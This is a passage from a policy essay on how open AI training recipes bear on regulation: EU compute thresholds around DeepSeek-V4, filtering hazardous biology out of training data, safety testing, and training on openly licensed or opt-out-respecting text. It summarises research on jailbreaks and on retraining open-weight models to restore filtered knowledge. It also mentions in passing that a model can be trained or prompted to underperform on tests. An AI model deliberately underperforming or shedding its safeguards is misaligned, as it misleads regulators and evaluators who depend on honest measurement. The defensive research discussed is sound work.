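If compute for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, it would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have been as far from the frontier around mid-2025 as the original threshold was in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. If growth has continued at that rate, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 is between 6 × 10^26 and just over 10^27.

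A threshold of 10^26 would also exempt every model in the table from the presumption of systemic risk. Most of the models still above it would come from closed developers, so outsiders could rarely calculate whether a particular model exceeded it.

### The examples in the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) kept the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk and introduced a lower threshold, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The guidelines support the lower threshold with calculations for eight small models, labelled A to H.

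The Commission does not name the eight models, but several have the same specifications as well-known open-weight models. Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, matches Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Models C, D and E match three of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Model H matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. So the Commission used open recipes to choose the lower legal threshold, but the guidelines contain no similar calculation for the higher one, 10^25.

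The examples in an earlier draft included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission removed them because academic groups and research nonprofits had built them purely for research, and it changed the proposed threshold as a result. Excluding these models is reasonable for a law about commercial products, but it also leaves out the kind of developer that tends to document its training most fully.

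Model H shows how uncertain these figures can be. The Commission started from 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But Meta reported training Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens, for which the rule of thumb gives less than 7 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's estimate and below the 10^23 threshold. Part of the difference may be chip time spent running larger Llama models, whose outputs Meta used to train the small one.

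The guidelines also specify which compute counts towards the 10^25 threshold, and they are stricter about synthetic data than Erben and colleagues are. If a developer generates 100 examples, keeps the best 10 and does not publish them, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for failed experiments, reward model training and any publicly accessible synthetic data. The Allen Institute could therefore exclude the compute used to generate Tülu's published examples, while a developer that kept the same examples private would have to count it.

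A developer can also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model in distillation. A small model trained on a frontier model's answers could therefore be well below the EU threshold, but New York's clause is meant to cover such models.

### How close DeepSeek-V4-Pro came

For V4-Pro, these counting rules decide which side of the threshold the model is on. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* says that the company trained both versions on more than 32 trillion tokens. With that figure, the rule of thumb gives:

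6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

On this estimate, about 6% more compute would take V4-Pro over the EU threshold. But the report's section on training gives 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro and 32 trillion only for V4-Flash. Using 33 trillion gives the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the table, which is only 3%, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, below the threshold. Rounding in the published numbers could not account for that difference, since 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would still give slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Several other factors could still put V4-Pro over the threshold.

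The rule of thumb leaves out most of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, and the engineers' own count for V3 was about 13% higher than the rule's estimate. The same margin would put V4-Pro at 1.09 × 10^25. The margin may be smaller for V4, which does this computation differently and is designed to use less compute on long texts, but even a quarter of it would be enough to bring V4-Pro to 10^25.

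Post-training compute also counts. The guidelines appear to include the compute used to distill the specialist teacher models into V4-Pro, but not the compute used to train those teachers. Distillation alone would close the gap if it used about a trillion tokens, which would be a lot for post-training. Generating private synthetic data could also close it. Producing 3 trillion tokens with a model of V4-Pro's size takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek has not disclosed how much of its training data its own models generated.

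V4-Pro therefore probably passed the threshold under the Commission's rules, although the report does not give enough detail to be sure. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so DeepSeek could honestly have reported a figure above or below it. Any later training by DeepSeek would also count toward the total, because the Commission treats a developer's updates as part of the original model.

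V4-Pro's training compute is just below the EU's threshold, which is where a developer would aim if it wanted to avoid the strictest duties. But one such model is not evidence that DeepSeek did this. The company could have chosen the model's size because of its supply of chips or data, or the cost of running the model.

An extra 3% of compute would make almost no difference to what V4-Pro can do, but it could determine whether DeepSeek has to evaluate the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. Any fixed threshold produces cases like this. A more serious problem is that, within months of V4-Pro's release, its successor may have reached similar ability with far less compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs about as well as V4-Pro in DeepSeek's internal tests of the two base models, while using only 8 or 16 billion parameters on each token. If DeepSeek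 trained it on the same number of tokens, it took at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve "regulatory oversight and further scrutiny". Defenders of thresholds can accept that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, as long as regulators can use it to decide where to look first, and easily enough that most developers never have to deal with them.

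Compute is useful for setting thresholds partly because developers have to plan and pay for large training runs in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will use before training begins. Benchmark scores are available only afterwards, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on a test. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

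Policymakers could also set a threshold in dollars, but Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure training cost. The argument over V3's cost shows the difficulty. Converting compute to dollars is also uncertain. The study equates 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million, while the GPU-hours for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B both imply about $16 million for the same amount of compute, at $2 per GPU-hour.

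The Act also provides ways to correct the filter's mistakes. Meta could argue that Llama 3.1 405B is no longer among the most advanced models and so does not belong in the strictest class. The Commission could designate V3 or V4-Flash to that class if it thought them capable enough.

A wrong classification is harder to correct when a model falls below the threshold than when it falls above. A company above the threshold has a strong incentive to come forward and must supply the evidence itself. If the model is below the threshold, the Commission or its scientific advisers have to notice it and make the case for covering it. DeepSeek's reports would give these officials and advisers a good start, but they would have much less evidence if a closed developer had built an equally efficient model.

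Hooker makes the more basic objection that the relationship between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, because smaller models often outperform larger ones. Much of the difference comes from data quality and better training methods, which a count of operations doesn't measure. V3 and V4.1-Flash, which both appeared after she wrote, are strong examples of this.

Erben and colleagues reply that the largest training runs still produce the most advanced abilities, and that the Commission can deal with exceptions by designation and by revising the threshold. The open recipes are consistent with the first claim for models in the same family trained at about the same time. V4-Pro used almost four times as much compute as V4-Flash and beat it on nearly every base-model test, by a wide margin on factual knowledge. Comparisons across developers and years are much less reliable, but a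 fixed legal threshold depends on them.

The computing a model does when it answers a question also complicates compute thresholds. DeepSeek offers V4 with three levels of reasoning effort, and at the highest level V4-Flash approaches V4-Pro on reasoning tasks. Training compute is the same at every level. Erben and colleagues leave methods that use more computing to answer a question out of the threshold because they expect other companies to apply them after release. That reason is weaker for V4, since DeepSeek itself trained the model to use the highest level and sells access to it.

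The open recipes therefore support using a compute threshold to decide which models to examine first, but they are weak evidence that models below it are safe or that any particular number is right. A regulator who relies on a threshold needs a way to find capable models below it and needs to revise the number often.

### Where the revisions stand

The EU has been slow to revise its threshold. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the regulatory news service MLex. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also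 supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and the criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note seen by MLex. This ordering is awkward because the argument for a higher threshold assumes that the Commission can identify dangerous models below it by other means.

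By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a new compute threshold, even though MLex expected tens of models to pass the existing one in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU amended the AI Act in May and postponed many of its other rules, but the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists no change to the threshold.

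Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2025 that would apply the 10^26 threshold nationally and require developers above it to take part in a federal testing programme. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

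## Using open models to show that a safety or data practice is feasible

Regulators can use an open model as an existence proof against a company that says a safety or data practice is impossible or too costly. If the open project also publishes its method and costs, legislators no longer have to take the company's word for it. Companies often claim less than outright impossibility, though, and "feasible" can mean at least four things:

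- technically possible, meaning that someone has done it and tests show that it worked
- affordable, meaning that a developer could bear the cost in money, computing time and staff
- possible without losing capability, meaning that the model is as useful as it would otherwise have been
- possible at the largest scale, meaning that it still works with far more compute and data than the open project had

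A small project can show that a practice is technically possible and, if it publishes its costs, that the practice is affordable. To find out whether the practice makes a model worse, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, which is much easier with small models. Universities and nonprofits can rarely pay for a run at the largest scale, so they usually have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

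### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Developers usually deal with dangerous requests by training a finished model to refuse them. The knowledge is still in the model, and once the weights are public, anyone can retrain it to answer. Developers could instead remove the dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. This may be impractical, because a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents and careless deletion could make the model worse at everything else.

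O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for DeepSeek-V3.

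The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms, and the program keeps them without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain dangerous material. The filter drops documents that score above a set level.

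The second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took a larger share of GPU time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,900 GPU-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the roughly 16,000 GPU-hours needed to train one of the models at 40% utilisation. The GPUs were probably idle for much of the filtering run, because the blocklist search runs on ordinary processors. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost less than $6,000, not counting the time of the experts who labelled the biology examples.

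The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of training compute for larger models. Training V3 took more than five times as much compute per token as training these models, so the same filter would have added only about 0.15% to its training compute.

Filtering also shrinks the training data. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. Much of that text was presumably harmless. A milder version used both stages in the final phase and removed about 5% of the documents there.

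### How well the filter worked

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. A model can get 46% right on the standard version by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no overall decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

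The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. One of these methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice test, but it failed quickly even when the team trained the model further on harmless Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models.

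O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data than computing time, because the dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to make. But they acknowledge that nobody understands well how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset.

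A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it. When the team provided a passage containing the answer, as a web search might, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences stopped an attack that combined retraining with a supplied passage.

The result does not extend to every kind of harm. Other researchers have found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and his co-authors suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a regulator could cite their work to support a duty to filter weapons-related biology, but not a general duty to filter "harmful content".

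The evidence on capability is also limited. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology test, and says none of its models can compete with others of the same size. It did not train the models to hold a conversation or work with images. So the experiment shows only that filtering did not hurt a fairly weak model's performance on standard tests.

### Filtering at commercial scale

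OpenAI has partly addressed the concern that a method which works at 6.9 billion parameters may fail at the size of a commercial model. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, with filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of the model's risks, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s. At 35% utilisation, that would be about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100 times the compute for one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

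OpenAI has filtered the training data for both a closed model and an open one, so it could hardly argue now that filtering is impossible or unaffordable. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of those that mentioned it had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether it worked. The public therefore has little evidence of what filtering achieves in commercial models.

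The main follow-up in 2026 was Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which tested how the effects of filtering change with scale, but on smaller models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi works at Anthropic, so this research comes partly from inside a closed developer. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page.

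The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. For their largest model, it would need less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match token filtering and about 1/30 to match document filtering. The filtered model scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

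That trend is encouraging, but the largest of these models is about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, and a trend among small models may not continue at larger sizes. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly strict filters. It also listed as open questions how well filtering works across languages and what to do about hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

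The most troubling of these questions is whether a model can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless text. A model that knows ordinary biology and reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed. The models that O'Brien, Rathi and their colleagues trained were probably too weak to do this, so filtering's success on them is poor evidence that it would work on a model that can. A regulator could reasonably require developers to filter their training data, since it costs little, but should not treat a highly capable model as safe just because its data was filtered.

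### Safety testing and the two versions of the R1 paper

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint on R1 described the model's training in detail but included no safety evaluation. The version that Guo and colleagues published in *Nature* that September supports neither of the conclusions a reader might have drawn from that omission: that DeepSeek had done no safety work, or that a company training models so cheaply could not afford any.

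For the safety report that accompanies the *Nature* version, DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful questions, in many languages, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek's separate risk-control system was also running. People who download the weights do not automatically get that system. DeepSeek also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce more workable plans for tasks such as making explosives, and that anyone could retrain the public model to weaken its protections.

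Both versions of the paper describe the same model. According to Scientific American, the team added details about safety in response to referees' comments. The January preprint mentioned safety training only to explain why R1 did worse than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese. The training had made R1 refuse to answer some of the questions.

Developers may leave safety out of a technical report for many reasons, such as thinking that other engineers are not interested, preferring not to tell attackers which defences they tested, or having done very little safety work. The omission does not show which reason applies, so a regulator who wants to know has to ask. It is weak evidence that the developer did little, and even weaker evidence that testing was impossible, since a developer that found it impossible would have good reason to say so.

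A regulator can cite the *Nature* version to show that a developer can run and publish safety tests like these, but not to show what they cost or whether they would delay a release. DeepSeek published the results eight months after it released R1, so they do not show that the company tested the model beforehand. The paper's breakdown of R1's cost has no entry for safety testing.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a better precedent for testing before release. A developer that tests an open-weight model only in its original form will miss the risk that someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* therefore examines how an attacker could disable some of the model's safety behaviour and measures the harm the altered model might do. The tests used a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, which had similar abilities to the finished one.

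*Deep Ignorance* is better evidence than OpenAI's example that a smaller developer could afford a retraining test, because OpenAI is very rich. Seventeen hours on two chips is 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour, or perhaps twice that on the newer chips the team used. The cost of computing time is therefore not a good reason to skip a basic retraining test on a small open-weight model. Retraining a model the size of R1 would cost far more, and experts would still have to design the tests and interpret the results.

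### OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords

No developer quoted so far said that filtering or safety testing was impossible, but OpenAI did make such a claim about training without copyrighted data. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked what options there were for building language models without such data. In written evidence dated 5 December that year, OpenAI (2024) replied that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It said that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts, scraps of software code and government documents. The company added that training a model only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment, but the model would not meet people's needs.

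OpenAI's claim is hard to dispute if read literally. Copyright usually applies to a work automatically, and the owner keeps it even after giving everyone permission to use the work. Wikipedia articles, for example, are under copyright, although their licence lets anyone copy and adapt them. A model trained only on such text would still have used copyrighted material.

Legislators had more reason to ask whether a developer could train a good model on text that its owners had agreed to share. OpenAI's answer to the committee mentioned century-old books but not this option. It also left out some recent material that is not under copyright, such as documents written by US federal employees.

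Two kinds of open project have since tested what a developer can do with less data. One uses only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. The other uses ordinary web pages but leaves out sites whose owners have told AI companies not to crawl them.

### Training on openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. The text includes research papers, software code, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which excluded works restricted to non-commercial use.

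Much of the work was checking that the licences were valid. People often repost someone else's writing under a licence they have no right to grant, and a web page may carry an open licence that applies only to one photograph. Kandpal and his co-authors used software to find pages with open-licence notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where everything was openly licensed. They warn that some mistakes probably remain.

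The team removed duplicates and poor-quality text, which shrank the collection to 1.8 terabytes. Most of the loss was code, which fell from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26. The remaining text comes to about 460 billion tokens. The team used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To get that many tokens, they had to repeat some sources, up to 16 times for the longer run.

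The table compares Comma with models trained on unlicensed text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday situations, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
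| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma is about as good overall as older models of the same size with the same amount of training. It does well on programming and academic knowledge, which fits its training data, a collection full of code and research papers. It does badly on HellaSwag, probably because the collection has little from personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages. Without the two programming tests, the shorter Comma run's average would be about a point below Llama 1's.

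A controlled experiment gives a clearer idea of how much performance drops when training is restricted to openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on their openly licensed text scored 40.8 on average, while the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored 43.7. Their text also beat every earlier openly licensed collection in the test, so better curation had already narrowed the gap, but about three points remained.

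The objection about scale is much stronger here than for filtering. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, only slightly larger than Comma, scored far higher after training on 36 trillion tokens. Kandpal and his co-authors reasonably say that they cannot make a fair comparison with a model that had at least 18 times as much training. But the amount of available text is part of the dispute. A developer would have to repeat the Comma data almost 80 times to train on as many tokens as Qwen3, and about 32 times to match the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. Earlier research suggests that repetition brings diminishing returns well before either point.

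The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Even if the Common Pile doubled again, it would be far smaller than the datasets behind leading models. Comma refutes the suggestion that a developer's only alternative is century-old books, but it does not refute OpenAI's claim, which was limited to "today's leading" models.

Other teams have repeated the exercise. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained entirely on the Common Pile. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, though its creators consider it infeasible to get consent from individual authors across the web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes how a Dutch team relied on permissive licences and written consent from copyright holders.

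Developers could also make up for scarce text by generating more. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a dataset of 211 billion tokens that mixes permissively licensed text with synthetic text and some material its creators consider low-risk. They report competitive results, with a strong gain in mathematics and programming, and conclude that developers can train capable models without indiscriminately scraping high-risk copyrighted data. Kandpal and his co-authors had avoided text from language models because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. If the synthetic text comes from such a model, a model trained on it still depends indirectly on the data its developer was trying to avoid.

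### Honouring website opt-outs

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a robots.txt file. Honouring these requests is a less demanding standard than using only openly licensed text, because a developer may use any page whose owner has not objected. OpenAI accepts the principle, and told the Lords that it had led the way in letting websites exclude their content. But many sites began to block AI crawlers only in 2023, when years of their pages were already in public datasets.

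For the Swiss model Apertus, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied these objections to old data as well:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed everything from that site, going back to 2013.
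4. If they could find no file, they kept the text.

This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team still had enough text to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The larger Apertus model took almost twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, so a developer cannot easily dismiss it as a laboratory experiment.

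Some of the same researchers had already measured how respecting opt-outs affects a model's performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the text from sites that had opted out. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 on ten general tests, and the one trained without the opted-out text averaged 42.8, a difference too small to mean anything. When they also removed text from 1,158 news publishers, to simulate an industry-wide refusal, the average was 42.6.

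The opt-outs did reduce the models' knowledge of some specialised subjects, especially medicine, where major publishers block crawlers. The models were also too weak to show every loss in performance. Both scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so neither had learned much of what that test measures. A larger model might have learned more from the missing text.

Respecting opt-outs has little effect on model performance partly because it doesn't remove all of the publishers' text, since other sites republish their articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with the *New York Times*, and found that respecting opt-outs reduced the share of such documents only from 0.35% to 0.27%. A publisher might find that unsatisfactory.

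The Apertus team compared the finished models with others of roughly similar size. The table's first two columns are for models after pretraining, and the last two are for the versions that answer users' questions.

| Model | General language | MMLU | Coding and mathematics | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 54.4 | 61.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
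| Llama 3.1 70B (3.3 in the last two columns) | 67.3 | 75.9 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 66.8 |

Apertus matches Llama on general language but is well behind on factual knowledge, coding and mathematics. This gap does not show that compliance made Apertus worse, though a company could cite it that way. OLMo 2, another fully open model, has less than half as many parameters as Apertus but also beats it in all three areas. The Apertus team devoted about 40% of the pretraining data to languages other than English. It had not yet used the kind of reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and coding, and it suspects that it set the 70B model's learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) too low. No one has trained a model of this size both with and without the opted-out text, so the effect of excluding that text at this scale is unknown.

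Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tried to address a different copyright complaint, that models repeat protected text to users word for word. They used Goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the training loss so that the model is never trained to reproduce a whole passage exactly. They tested this at 70 billion parameters by putting passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. Given the start of such a passage, the model produced a continuation barely closer to the original than it did for books outside its training data.

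Apertus is stronger evidence than Comma that a developer can follow its data rule at scale, but Apertus's rule gives copyright owners less control over their work. Most authors whose work Apertus used never gave permission, and many may not know that they could have objected. The rule also may not satisfy European law. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* points out that owners in the EU can opt out in any machine-readable form, of which robots.txt is only one. The Apertus team designed its filters to comply with the data provisions of the EU AI Act, but that does not establish that the model complies.

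### Who has used this evidence

Filtering has had the most official attention. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written to inform governments, calls filtering an effective way to limit some unwanted capabilities and says it shows promise for making open-weight models harder to tamper with. The report also warns about high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality, and says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Governments have to decide whether to turn this advice into a rule.

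The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, lists training data filtering as a possible safety measure and commits signatories to obeying robots.txt when they crawl the web. The EU published the code in July 2025, before *Deep Ignorance* or Apertus appeared, so it could not have been based on either. Both are more useful for defending the code against any company that calls it too demanding.

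The House of Lords inquiry also came too early to use the newer projects. In 2024 the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". Its chair, Baroness Stowell, said the government's reluctance to act amounted to endorsing technology firms' practices. Kandpal and his co-authors published the Common Pile in June 2025. A committee hearing the same evidence from OpenAI today could ask how much worse the company's models would be if trained only on openly licensed text, and ask to see the experiments.

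So far, mostly researchers have drawn policy conclusions from the Common Pile and similar datasets. These datasets might be less useful to lawyers than to legislators. Copyright owners have brought numerous lawsuits against AI developers, and could cite Comma or Apertus to argue that a developer had alternatives. But even if a court agreed, it could still find that the copying was legal. OpenAI told the Lords that, in its view, copyright law does not forbid training, and no open model can show whether that is correct.

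## When an open recipe can support a rule for closed developers

Lawmakers usually want AI rules to cover closed developers, because those companies have the most capable models. The published recipes come from other companies. A lawmaker who uses one to justify a rule for closed developers has to rely on some or all of four premises:

- accuracy, meaning that what the developer published is true
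- completeness, meaning that the developer left out nothing that would change the conclusion
- similarity, meaning that the closed developer's situation is alike in the respects that matter
- currency, meaning that developers still train models in much the same way

The premises a lawmaker needs depend on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Accuracy | Completeness | Similarity | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
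| Some developer can do it with this much | needed | needed | | |
| A closed developer could do it too | needed | needed | needed | |
| Closed developers do it this way | needed | needed | needed | needed |
| No developer can do it with less | does not follow | does not follow | does not follow | does not follow |

One real case is enough to show that some developer can train a given kind of model with a given amount of compute. Some reporting errors would not change that conclusion. If DeepSeek had used fewer GPU-hours than it reported for V3, 2.788 million would still be sufficient. Omissions, such as undisclosed distillation, weaken the conclusion more, because a developer without a stronger model to learn from might need more compute. The age of the disclosure does not weaken it, because a method that worked in 2024 still works on the same kind of model.

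The conclusion that closed developers do it this way depends on all four premises. Similarity is the hardest to check because the closed developers hold the evidence. Currency is also doubtful for V3, because its post-training took 0.2% of its GPU-hours, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, since two similar companies can make different choices.

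A successful training run shows that the minimum compute needed for a result is no higher than the amount used, and further successes can only lower that figure. An open recipe can therefore never establish that no developer could achieve the same result with less compute. Evidence of a minimum would have to come from theory or from competent attempts that failed with less compute, and developers seldom publish their failures.

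*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, is the main official report to reason from DeepSeek's example. It argues that a threshold based on company size could miss important developers, since DeepSeek shows that "many small entities" can build influential and potentially risky models. One example shows that such a threshold can miss a developer, but not that many small developers can build such models. DeepSeek was also small only in staff. It had a rich parent company and a large stock of chips, so a threshold based on spending might have covered it.

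The California report also treats R1 as evidence that developers now need less compute to build a model of a given ability, because models can use more compute when they answer. R1 supports the point about building a model, but a model that reasons at length uses more compute every time it answers. The published training figures leave that compute out, so they can't show whether the total went up or down.

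### One claim from each debate

DeepSeek's claim about training V3 on H800s is probably accurate, but it is incomplete because it covers only the final run. No chip rule should depend on the conclusion some people have drawn from it, that a company needs only about 2,000 weakened chips to build a leading model. The disclosure can support a narrower claim, that slowing the links between chips did not stop a skilled company from training a model like V3, because this requires only a true account of that one run. In hindsight, the narrower claim supports the US government's decision to restrict the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published the recipe.

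A model below the EU compute threshold may still need close attention, because no collection of recipes could establish that no developer can build a worrying model with less compute. The threshold can therefore serve only as a first filter.

The safety claim is that closed developers could filter dangerous biology out of their training data. *Deep Ignorance* describes its method and results in detail, so the disclosure is fairly strong on accuracy and completeness. Evidence from small models alone would leave similarity to closed models in doubt, but OpenAI has described filtering the data for GPT-4o, a closed model. The claim is sound enough to support a rule requiring closed developers to filter.

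### Who publishes, and why it matters

Developers decide whether to publish a recipe, and those that do are mostly challengers. Some are companies trying to catch up with the leaders, and others are nonprofits and universities that want people to build on their work. A challenger with fewer chips has a strong reason to emphasise efficiency, since nearly matching the best model is more impressive when done cheaply. A leading company has less to prove and would reveal more to competitors by publishing.

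According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers of open-weight models were more transparent on average than closed developers in 2024, especially about how they built their models. But open-weight developers vary a lot. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, for example, had low scores in 2025.

Suppose, for example, that ten developers build equally good models, at costs of $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $100 million. The average cost is $55 million. If only the three developers with the lowest costs publish, the average published cost is $20 million. An analyst who takes that as typical will be wrong by almost a factor of three, even if every published figure is accurate.

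Developers also choose which results to publish, and a company that trains several models will describe the one that worked. Journalists and policymakers then pay most attention to the most surprising claims, which are more likely than ordinary ones to contain a mistake or an omission. Research on safety methods has a similar problem, because a team whose filter ruined its model has less reason to publish the result.

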